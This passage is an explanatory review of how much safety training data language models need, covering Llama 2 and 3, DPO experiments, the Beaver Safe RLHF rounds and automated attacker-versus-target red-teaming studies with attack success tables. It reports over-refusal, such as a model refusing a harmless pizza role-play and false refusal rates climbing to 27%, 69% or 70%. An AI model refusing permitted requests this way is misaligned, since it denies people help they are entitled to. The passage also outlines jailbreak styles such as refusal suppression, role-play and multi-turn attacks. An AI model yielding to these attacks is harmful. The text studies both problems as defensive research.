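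Similarly, a steady average helpfulness score can hide a few bad refusals. A third prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The model trained on half of the safety data played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness. The model trained on all of it refused, calling the topic inappropriate for a professional setting, and scored 0.04. As safety data increased, false refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, but stayed at or below about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts.

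The finding about helpfulness also applies only to safety shares of up to 10%. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes what can happen at higher shares. Its developers expanded their refusal data from 50 harmful seed prompts to 465 while keeping the number of general examples fixed, as Meta had done with its helpfulness data. Because their dataset was small, the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the original proportion fixed most of the problem.

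### Why the safety score is not a violation rate

To get a violation rate from reward-model scores, Meta would have to choose a cutoff and count every response that scored below it as a violation. Meta's 0.15 cutoff would give a misleading rate, because it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses, and only 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses with the same proportion of unsafe ones as Meta's safety comparisons, which works out at 44%:

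- Unsafe responses: 440
- Unsafe responses below the cutoff: 0.55 × 440 = 242
- All responses below the cutoff: 242 / 0.89 = 272, including 30 safe ones
- Unsafe responses above the cutoff: 440 − 242 = 198

If additional safety data replaced all 272 low-scoring responses with safe ones, the tail below 0.15 would disappear, but the violation rate would still be almost 20%. A higher cutoff would catch more unsafe responses, since about 90% of those in Meta's tests scored below 0.5. But a cutoff of 0.5 would also count the harmless stir-fry answer, which scored 0.47, as a violation.

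The opposite error, flagging safe responses as unsafe, matters more as models improve. In the example, the cutoff flags 30 of the 560 safe responses, or about 5%. At the same error rate, if a model's true violation rate were 4%, the cutoff would flag 22 unsafe responses in every 1,000, along with about 51 safe ones. Around 70% of the flagged responses would be false alarms. Human raters could have avoided the problem by judging a sample of responses from each of the six models, as they did for the finished Llama 2-Chat.

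The scores also aren't attack success rates, because Meta used a fixed set of test prompts. The experiment did well on the first two requirements of a clean test, a common starting model and a single changing variable, but it lacked a clearly independent judge and adaptive attackers.

Meta did not publish violation rates by round for Llama 2-Chat or, later, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. According to the Llama 3 report, red-teamers found that certain attacks on the model's use of tools, such as swapping words in a search query, worked on many early checkpoints. Several other attacks remained effective across checkpoints, particularly in combination. These observations suggest uneven progress but include no rates.

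### How much safety data different models need

For Llama 3, Meta studied the share of safety data with more suitable measures, comparing violation rates with false refusal rates across different data mixes. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe, and it had a less favourable trade-off between the two kinds of error. Meta attributes this to larger models being better at distinguishing adversarial requests from harmless ones that look similar. It therefore used different safety mixes for different model sizes.

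This result limits how far other developers can apply the Llama 2 curve to their own models. If a small model reaches a given violation rate with a safety share of 10%, a larger one may need a smaller share and may also refuse fewer harmless requests. Meta's tests were internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures.

The kind of safety data mattered as well as the amount. Llama 3's developers added "borderline" examples, which resemble dangerous requests but should be answered, and used a higher proportion of them in harder risk areas. They also found that safety training in English didn't readily carry over to other languages. Some languages benefited from training in related ones, while others needed more data of their own. Two models with the same overall share of safety data could therefore have very different violation rates in a language such as Thai.

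Touvron and colleagues also report that models needed fewer safety examples to become reasonably safe when their pretraining data had been filtered less aggressively. Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data partly for this reason. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but the finding is another reason not to treat 100,000 samples, or a tenth of the mix, as a general requirement.

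### Later experiments that measured attack success

Within months of Llama 2's release, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) described a similar experiment on the original LLaMA. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data reduced harmful responses, as measured by a reward model and a content moderation tool. But on harmless prompts that looked unsafe, human annotators often preferred answers from the model fine-tuned without safety data. Later studies have counted successful attacks directly.

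The most detailed results come from Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO minimises the same loss as a reward model, but calculates each response's score from the chat model's own probabilities:

score = β × ln(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

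Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, this way on between 100 and 63,094 comparisons from a public safety dataset. They repeated the experiment with a filtered set of 5,406 comparisons, each with one safe and one unsafe response.

They then tested each model on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, adding instructions designed to suppress refusals. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, classified each response by whether it gave usable help. The original model had an attack success rate of 34.9%.

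| Comparisons used | Attack success rate, full dataset | Attack success rate, filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 for the filtered set) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

More safety data clearly led to fewer successful attacks. On the full dataset, the success rate kept falling up to the largest amount, although each additional thousand comparisons reduced it less. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons cut the rate by 3.5 percentage points, and the next 20,000 cut it by 4.1. The benchmark has 313 requests, so the sampling error is around two points. Small differences between neighbouring rows therefore aren't reliable, but the overall trend is far too large to be chance.

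The quality of the comparisons mattered even more than their number. The 5,406 filtered comparisons nearly eliminated successful attacks, while the full dataset, with over eleven times as many, left about one in ten. This is likely because many comparisons in the full dataset pair two safe responses or two unsafe ones. When both are unsafe, DPO still trains the model to favour the less harmful one, even though it is also harmful. Most of Meta's safety comparisons also paired two responses of the same kind, so the running total of comparisons doesn't reliably show how much safety training a model has had.

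Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment confounds the amount of data with the amount of training, because they made two passes over each dataset. With batches of 256 comparisons, a model trained on 100 comparisons gets only about two updates, while one trained on the full dataset gets nearly 500. The curve may start flat partly because the models with the least data trained so little. But this can't explain the advantage of the filtered set, since the model trained on it got about 42 updates.

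The automated judge was independent of training and agreed with a human reviewer on 98.6% of 624 responses. All of those responses came from models before any safety training, so the check doesn't establish the judge's accuracy on responses from safety-trained models. The attack was fixed in advance, as in Meta's experiment.

After training on the filtered set, the small model had a near-zero attack success rate, but it refused 69% of harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal, up from 48%. When Guan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 5,406 comparisons, the success rate of these attacks fell from 29.7% to zero, and over-refusal also fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. These results fit Meta's finding that smaller models have a harder trade-off, though the two models also come from different developers.

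An earlier experiment tested whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar attacks. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) attacked four finished chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They paired each model's unsafe answers with safe answers from other models, which gave them between 2,153 and 6,410 comparisons per model for DPO. The procedure resembles one round of red teaming and repair, the step missing from Anthropic's weekly updates.

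The test used topics and attack styles absent from training. Attack success fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, and three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 comparisons. The fourth, Qwen-2.5-7B, kept improving at a roughly constant rate. A model's developer mattered more than its size. After 1,000 comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

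Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of attack styles and topics in training. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of comparisons had a stronger effect. Their judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human reviewers on about 78% of responses. This disagreement is a substantial source of error in the success rates, but the reviewers agreed with each other only about 75% of the time.

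One of the two DPO experiments levelled off after about 2,000 comparisons, while the other was still improving at 63,000. The difference probably comes from the data. Every comparison in the 2025 experiment paired a safe answer with an unsafe one that the model had written. Guan and colleagues' filtered set was closest to this, and training on it also reduced the attack success rate fastest.

Other studies also suggest that a modest amount of well-chosen data can be enough. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that, in most settings, training on 25% to 50% of the available successful attacks worked about as well as training on all of them. *DataRx* (2026) found that mixing randomly selected safety examples into task-specific fine-tuning gave inconsistent protection, and concluded that some examples correct the model much more effectively than others.

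Adding much more safety data can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expanded their training set to 50,000 comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in one test and 70% in a harder version. The largest Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 comparisons. A developer who adds safety data every round could therefore pass the point, which varies by model, where more data mainly produces refusals.

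Safety gains can also fade when later training contains no safety data. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained models on 20,000 harmless instructions. The success rate of the refusal-suppressing attack then rose from 0.3% to 17.0% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that of a role-playing attack rose from 6.7% to 86.9% on a 14-billion-parameter model. Meta's experiment avoided this by mixing safety and helpfulness samples in the same training run. If a developer continues from the previous round's weights, including safety data in the latest round may matter more than the total amount collected so far.

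## Three rounds of Safe RLHF in the Beaver models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares the share of harmful responses before and after three rounds of training, whereas Meta published no violation rates by round for Llama 2-Chat. The Peking University team started with Alpaca-7B, an open chat model built on Meta's original LLaMA, and trained three successive versions, Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. On a set of test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. But the training settings changed between rounds, and the team reports no new attacks on the final model.

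### Separate labels for harm and helpfulness

Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or harmful. A response was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The workers then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

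To test whether separate labels helped, the team had crowdworkers give a single overall preference for the same first-round responses. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety with separate labels. Conventional RLHF on the single preferences made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. The effect of one round therefore depends on how developers label and use the data, as well as on how much they collect.

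### The cost model

The reward model learns only from the helpfulness rankings, in the usual way. A second model, the cost model, learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives more harmful responses a higher score. Its loss for a pair has three terms:

loss = −log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more × C_more) − log σ(s_less × C_less)

C_more and C_less are the costs of the more harmful and less harmful responses, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the standard comparison loss. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one that has a cost of zero, on the border between safe and harmful.

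When both responses in a pair are harmful, costs of 3 and 1 give the cost model a loss of 0.49. Costs of 1 and −1 give a loss of 1.75, because a cost of −1 wrongly labels a harmful response as safe. An ordinary preference model would have the same loss for both sets, since its loss depends only on the gap, which is 2 in each. When Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary preference model on the first-round harmlessness rankings, it matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, compared with 95.62% for the first-round cost model.

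### The constrained objective

Safe RLHF treats safety as a limit to respect and helpfulness as the quantity to maximise:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ −d

The team chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Ideally every response would have a cost below zero, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the team limited the average instead. The average can satisfy the limit even when some responses are harmful. For example, if 90 responses have a cost of −6 each and 10 harmful ones have a cost of +6, the average is −4.8, which satisfies a limit of −3.

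A multiplier, λ, sets how much the cost counts during training. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, each response in effect earns:

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 4, cost has 80% of the total weight, and with λ at 0.25 it has 20%. Training repeatedly adjusts λ according to the current average cost:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost + d)

In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and d was 0. With these settings, an average cost of +2 would break the limit and raise λ to 1.02, while an average cost of −2 would meet it and lower λ to 0.98. λ keeps rising in small steps while the model is too harmful. Once the model is safe enough, λ falls and training shifts back towards helpfulness. Meta's rule for combining its two reward models had no such feedback.

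The team also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights each improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still rated the results worse than those of Safe RLHF.

### What each round added

| Round | Model that wrote the responses | Prompts | Red-team prompts among them | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
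| 1 | Alpaca-7B | 5,318 | 0 | 31,335 |
| 2 | Beaver-v1 | 4,893 | 464 | 30,523 |
| 3 | Beaver-v2 | 5,550 | 636 | 33,300 |

The first round's safety prompts came from public datasets, including Anthropic's red-team attacks. Before the second and third rounds, the Beaver researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Anthropic's weekly updates lacked this cycle. Some attacks on the Beaver models asked the model to play a role or to argue for the advantages of something harmful. Others dictated the opening words of the answer or asked for a program that discriminated by race.

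Every comparison had both a helpfulness ranking and a harmlessness ranking, so the two kinds of data grew at the same rate. Labelling and checking took about three weeks per round, and annotation cost about $70,000 in total.

### Where most of the reduction happened

Dai and colleagues plot the share of harmful responses from Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2 on the test set but do not give the numbers. Their training data provides a rough substitute, because crowdworkers labelled the safety of each model's responses before the next round. The last column below counts both responses in each "both harmful" pair and one response in each mixed pair.

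| Model | Both safe | One safe, one harmful | Both harmful | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 41% | 15% | 44% | 51% |
| Beaver-v1 | 62% | 18% | 21% | 30% |
| Beaver-v2 | 83% | 11% | 6% | 11% |

By this estimate, the first round cut the harmful share by about 22 percentage points and the second by another 18. The second cut was proportionally larger, at about 60% compared with 40% for the first.

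The team changed the mix of prompts each round, so these figures don't come from a fixed test set. The share of safety prompts it classed as already solved rose from 7% to 30% and then 45%. Such prompts lower the share of harmful output, while the new red-team prompts probably raise it. The 11% for Beaver-v2 also can't be compared with the 2.45% for Beaver-v3, because they come from different prompts.

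The third round seems to have mainly improved helpfulness. According to the team, Beaver-v2 was already safe enough that training tended to maintain its harmlessness rather than improve it. This is how the multiplier should work, so harmlessness levelling off in the third round doesn't show that more safety data had stopped being useful.

The third round's data may also have been less informative about harm. It contained the most comparisons but only 3,688 pairs of one safe and one harmful response, down from 5,398 in the second round. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, pairs of this kind reduced attack success fastest. Having fewer of them should matter less here, because the cost model also learns from the safety label on each response.

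The team also had people and GPT-4 compare the models. Beaver-v3's Elo gains over Alpaca-7B were:

| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +238 | +364 |
| GPT-4 | +268 | +245 |

The human harmlessness score corresponds to an 80% win rate. Elo scores are poor at detecting further progress at this level. If raters considered only whether each response was harmful and split ties evenly, halving a model's harmful share from 5% to 2.5% would raise its lead over Alpaca-7B by only about a dozen Elo points.

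The helpfulness gains suggest that Beaver-v3 didn't become safe merely by giving useless answers. The team didn't separately measure how often it refused harmless requests.

### How clean the test was

All three versions descend from the same model, and crowdworkers judged them on the same test prompts. But several training settings changed along with the data:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
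|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| α, the speed at which λ adjusts | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on Alpaca's original fine-tuning data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The stricter limit matters most. It would probably have reduced harm in the second round even without new comparisons or red-team prompts. The team credits red teaming with making the later models less harmful, but it didn't train a version without the red-team prompts, so how much they contributed is unknown.

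Dai and colleagues also did not train Alpaca-7B once on all 95,158 comparisons, which could have separated the effect of repeated training from the effect of better data. They explained in their 2023 preprint that they collected the data iteratively and needed the intermediate models for red teaming, which is a good practical reason for working in rounds.

Unlike Anthropic and Meta, the team started each round from the previous version, and it penalised drift from that version rather than from Alpaca-7B. The Beaver models show no sign of the lasting damage that Wolf and colleagues found with this approach, since people rated the final version as both more helpful and more harmless. One reason may be that the team compared snapshots within each run and chose one that was well trained but not yet over-optimised.

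The human judges are a strength of the study, because the 2.45% figure doesn't depend on the cost model that training tried to satisfy. The test prompts are a greater concern. They came from three sources:

- prompts the team wrote for the 14 harm categories
- prompts from public datasets, which the team kept out of training
- a selected 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase

The paper doesn't say whether the team also kept the selected red-team prompts out of training. Even if it did, testing on these prompts favours Beaver-v3, because the team built the set by examining successful attacks on Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, then trained Beaver-v3 on similar prompts. Meta's retests of earlier attacks had the same weakness.

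A fair comparison would have needed another phase of red teaming in which the same people attacked all three versions. The published examples show Beaver-v3 refusing prompts that had worked on its predecessors, but they include no attacks designed for Beaver-v3. The training and tests also covered only single-turn conversations, so the 2.45% figure is weak evidence about attackers who can follow up on a refusal.

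### Later tests and later work

The final model's weights are public as PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v3.0*, so outside researchers can run such attacks themselves. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called InferenceGuard on both Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3. The method leaves a model's weights unchanged and searches among possible continuations for a useful response that stays within a safety budget. The budget applies to each response, so safe responses cannot offset harmful ones in an average.

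With InferenceGuard, Alpaca-7B's responses were safe 91.04% of the time and Beaver-v3's 100% of the time. Both rates include the effect of InferenceGuard, so they don't show how safe the models are on their own. The difference is consistent with Beaver-v3 being the safer model, but Alpaca-7B's result also suggests that developers can get much of the reduction in harmful output without further rounds of training.

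*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) also questions whether so much human labour is necessary. The researchers combined helpfulness rankings and safety labels into a single target for supervised training, which removes the need for reinforcement learning. Their method improved the harmlessness of open models by 15% with a public dataset, and by 13% with only 1,500 red-team prompts. They report matching the safety of methods that rely heavily on human labour, with less than 10% of the computing and human work. They measured these results on benchmarks, not in live attacks.

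Much of the later work uses Beaver as a baseline or reuses its judges. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) describes the released Beaver model as a strong safety improvement over Alpaca. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) compare their methods with Beaver-v1, so they provide no evidence about the later rounds. Both papers also use the released Beaver-v1 cost model for training and for scoring the results. *One-Shot Safety Alignment* adds GPT-4 as a second judge.

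*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to meet the safety limit with high probability, but it too scores responses with the cost model used in its training. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses the Beaver project's "unified" cost model, which Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds, and replaces GPT-4 with GPT-5.1 as the second judge.

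The unified cost model classified 85.83% of responses correctly in the team's tests, which is accurate enough to detect a large change but not to measure rare harm. If it were equally accurate on safe and harmful responses, it would put Alpaca-7B's harmful response rate of 53.08% at about 52%, and Beaver-v3's rate of 2.45% at about 16%.

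## Repeated rounds against automated attackers

Meta and the Beaver team relied on people to attack each new version of their models, which is slow and expensive. Other researchers train a second language model to write the attacks. They retrain both the attacker and the target in every round, so each version of the target faces new attacks aimed at its remaining weaknesses. In the three main experiments of this kind, harmful output on fixed tests fell in every round. The success rate of the new attacks is harder to interpret because it also depends on how much the attacker has improved.

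### Four rounds of MART

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, uses supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. The reward models only select the examples that the attacker and target models learn to imitate.

The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,850 ordinary instructions and used the result as the starting point for both the attacker and the target. They also wrote about 2,400 risky prompts, using roughly 1,700 for training and the rest for testing. Each round works as follows:

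1. The attacker receives prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers the new prompts.
3. One reward model scores each answer for safety, and another scores it for helpfulness.
4. If an answer scores low for safety, the prompt becomes a training example for the attacker.
5. If an answer scores high for both safety and helpfulness, it becomes a training example for the target.

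Few of the target's early answers were good enough to train on, so in the first round the team added safety context distillation, which Meta had used for Llama 2-Chat. In the last round, they added rejection sampling. The amount of data was still small. In one comparison, the best selection thresholds kept only 272 answers, and looser thresholds that kept up to 688 did no better.

| Violation rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
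|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's 752 test prompts | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| 2,312 of Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| New attacks | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

The violation rate on the team's own prompts fell by 84.7% over four rounds, and more than half of the drop came in the first round. The last round reduced violations only from 44 to 36, which could be due to chance.

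These rates come from the same safety reward model that selected the training data. When human annotators judged the answers to the team's prompts, the violation rate fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about 54%. That is a fall of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 26.6 when the reward model was the judge. A judge that has the same error rates on two models can't measure a larger difference than the true one, so either the reward model's error rates differed between the two models it judged, or the annotators missed many violations.

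The reward model also flagged violations by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat at only about half the rate that human evaluators did. It therefore seems to miss violations by safety-trained models in general, not only by the model trained on its selections.

Helpfulness scores on the team's 480 ordinary prompts were 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first, and they barely changed on a public benchmark. Ge and colleagues kept the losses this small without adding helpfulness data during the rounds. But ordinary prompts don't test whether the model began to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

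### SEAS and MTSA

Two later projects kept the basic loop but changed how the models learn. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained both the attacker and the target with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of responses. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the attacks to conversations of up to five turns.

| | MART | SEAS | MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | LLaMA 65B | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B and Llama 2-Chat 7B |
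| Target's training | Imitates its own good answers | DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers | Reinforcement learning on the outcome of the conversation |
| Attacker's training | Imitates successful attacks | DPO | DPO |
| Rounds | 4 | 3 | 3 |

MART trains its target model only on prompts that the model has already answered well. SEAS also uses the failures, by pairing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. Each SEAS round produced 125,000 combinations of attack and response, and 2,000 pairs were selected from these to train the target. SEAS mixed them with 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each later round, so the share of safety data fell from 22% to 12.5%.

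In MTSA, an early reply may be harmless in itself but make a harmful one more likely later. Training therefore scores a reply by how the conversation ends. For two possible replies at the same point, the loss is:

loss = [(1/η) × (g₁ − g₂) − (R₁ − R₂)]²

Here g is the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to write a reply than the previous model was, R is the reward at the end of the resulting conversation, and η is a constant. If the two conversations end with rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, the loss is zero when the first term equals 0.5. Training therefore raises the probability of a reply more if it leads to a much better ending than if it leads to a slightly better ending, whereas DPO uses only which reply was better.

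| Attack success rate on fixed tests | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAS: its own test set | 62.20% | 21.35% | 10.95% | 7.00% |
| SEAS: BeaverTails | 24.86% | 7.14% | 6.14% | 5.14% |
| SEAS: Anthropic's red-team prompts | 20.36% | 3.80% | 3.20% | 2.50% |
| MTSA (Zephyr): BeaverTails | 24.50% | 16.50% | 14.00% | 11.50% |
| MTSA (Zephyr): CoSafe, multi-turn | 41.20% | 27.58% | 21.83% | 18.78% |

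The first round again brought the largest reduction on every test. The two projects used different judges, so their BeaverTails results aren't directly comparable. SEAS also started from a model with no safety training, which left more room for improvement. MTSA's other target, Llama 2-Chat, had already been through Meta's rounds of RLHF, but its rate on CoSafe still fell from 39.40% to 15.42%.

Unlike the Beaver team, Diao and colleagues also trained the original target once on the data from all three rounds. Attacks on this model succeeded 26.75% of the time on their test set, compared with 7.00% for the target trained in rounds, and it scored lower on a test of general ability. More data therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage of training in rounds. One possible reason is that the later data came from improved models, whose mistakes the original target would rarely have made.

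The models kept their general ability in both projects. The MTSA paper reports conflicting results on over-refusal. In a table, the Zephyr model's false refusal score falls from 0.283 to 0.231, but the paper also states that over-refusal rose by 5.62%.

### Why success by round is ambiguous

MART's success rates for new attacks are hard to interpret because both the attacker and the target change between rounds. In the second round, violations on the fixed prompts fell by a third, but new attacks succeeded slightly more often. The attacker had probably improved too. In the fourth round, the success rate of new attacks halved while the fixed-test results barely changed. The target may have learned to resist this particular attacker, or the attacker may have become weaker.

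Cross-testing can separate these explanations. Researchers save every version of both models and run each attacker against each target. In this invented example, both sides improve:

| Attack success rate | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **30%** | 15% | 8% |
| Attacker 2 | 50% | **30%** | 16% |
| Attacker 3 | 70% | 48% | **30%** |

Each row falls from left to right because later targets resist the same attacker better, and each column rises from top to bottom because later attackers do better against the same target. A developer who tested only the current attacker against the current target would see just the bold figures, which stay at 30%, and could wrongly conclude that the rounds had achieved nothing.

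In a second invented example, the target never changes and the attacker gets worse:

| Attack success rate | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **30%** | 30% | 30% |
| Attacker 2 | 20% | **20%** | 20% |
| Attacker 3 | 10% | 10% | **10%** |

The flat rows show that safety did not improve, even though the bold figures now fall from 30% to 10%.

Ge and colleagues did not publish a cross-test, so the fall in MART's success rate for new attacks, from 29.74% to 10.21%, remains ambiguous. Diao and colleagues published a full grid for SEAS:

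| Attack success rate | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | **54.89%** | 16.44% | 6.33% | 3.12% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.21% | **59.02%** | 14.55% | 7.08% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.28% | 90.55% | **51.47%** | 24.92% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.17% | 97.06% | 92.93% | **73.97%** |

The success rate of attackers against the target from the same round rose from 54.89% to 73.97%. The target still became much more resistant to earlier attackers, and the original attacker's success rate fell from 54.89% to 3.12%.

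The result also depends on which side trained more recently. Each new attacker learned from attacks on the previous target and succeeded against that target about 90% of the time in every round. Each new target learned from the previous attacker's prompts and cut that attacker's success rate to between 15% and 25%. A developer could therefore report very different figures for the same project depending on when in the cycle it tested.

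The final SEAS target failed on 7.00% of the fixed test prompts but on 73.97% of the final attacker's prompts. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, built on the same pretrained model, failed on 5.50% and 17.70%, respectively. The gap between the two models is much larger on the attacker's prompts, partly because the attacker had trained against earlier SEAS targets. The same automated classifier selected the training pairs and judged the results, so some of the later attackers' success may come from exploiting its errors.

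Guo and colleagues report one row and one column of such a grid for Zephyr, and both the attacker and the target improved. Attackers from the three rounds succeeded against the original target 67.0%, 71.0% and 74.5% of the time. The final attacker's success rate fell from 74.5% against the original target to 42.5%, 30.5% and 23.5% against its three later versions.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains AI agents against evolving attacks. The attack success rate stayed nearly flat, going from 55.81% for the first attacker against the original target to 49.82% for the final attacker against the final target. This small drop understates the target's progress because the attacker also improved. The final attacker succeeded against the original target 92.59% of the time.

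The newest attacker isn't always the strongest. *FORK* (2026) tested four attackers against five versions of a guardrail for AI agents. The third attacker was the most effective against the first three versions, the second attacker against the fourth, and the newest attacker only against the fifth. The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first guardrail update and to 32.7% after the second, but the next two updates didn't lower it further. These tests used the training tasks, so they don't show how the guardrail handles unfamiliar ones.

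### Attackers not seen in training

A target can resist every attacker in a grid and still be vulnerable to other methods, because all the attackers descend from the same model. Guo and colleagues tested the Zephyr target against two outside multi-turn methods:

| Attack success rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| RedQueen | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |

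These results are good evidence that the training protected the target from more than its own attacker. But the methods weren't entirely unfamiliar, because the team had based its attacker's initial examples on a classification of existing multi-turn attacks. Diao and colleagues used two outside attack methods on public models but not on their own targets, so SEAS offers no comparable evidence.

### Training both sides by reinforcement learning

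More recent methods train both the attacker and the target with reinforcement learning. The attacker rewrites a request, the target answers, and a judge's verdict determines the reward for each. These methods update the attacker and target continuously or in short alternating phases, so they usually have training steps instead of a few distinct rounds.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and target. The team proves that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the reward model will rate the target's response to any prompt as safe. However, training may never reach one, and the guarantee depends on how accurately the reward model judges safety.

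Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for the attacker and the target. They argue that the attacker shouldn't receive the opposite of the target's reward, because it could then win by making the target write gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker succeeds if the target complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A judge rejects rewritten requests that change the original meaning. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models but trains one while freezing the other.

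All three teams tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against PAIR, an outside method in which a language model revises its attack after each reply:

| Team running the test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | – | – |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | – |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | – | 7.2% |

Each method reduced attack success, AdvGame by far the most. But Self-RedTeam's results range from 18.5% to 37.2%, so testing conditions matter almost as much as some of the training methods. AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam in one team's test is therefore more informative than a comparison of results from different teams.

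AdvGame training by Paulus and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B safer, but the model's compliance with harmless requests disguised to look harmful fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Qwen's compliance fell much less, from 100% to 94.4%.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from training the attacker. In AdvGame, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time against a target trained with a fixed attacker and 8.5% when the attacker also trained, but on HarmBench the rates were close, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Liu and colleagues also found that self-play protected better than training on a static set of attacks. In MAGIC, however, the success rate on WildJailbreak was lower with a frozen attacker, at 12.7% compared with 19.8% when the attacker also trained. The target trained with the improving attacker complied with more harmless requests, 94.5% compared with 81.2% in one test. An improving attacker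 may therefore help a target distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without always making it harder to attack.

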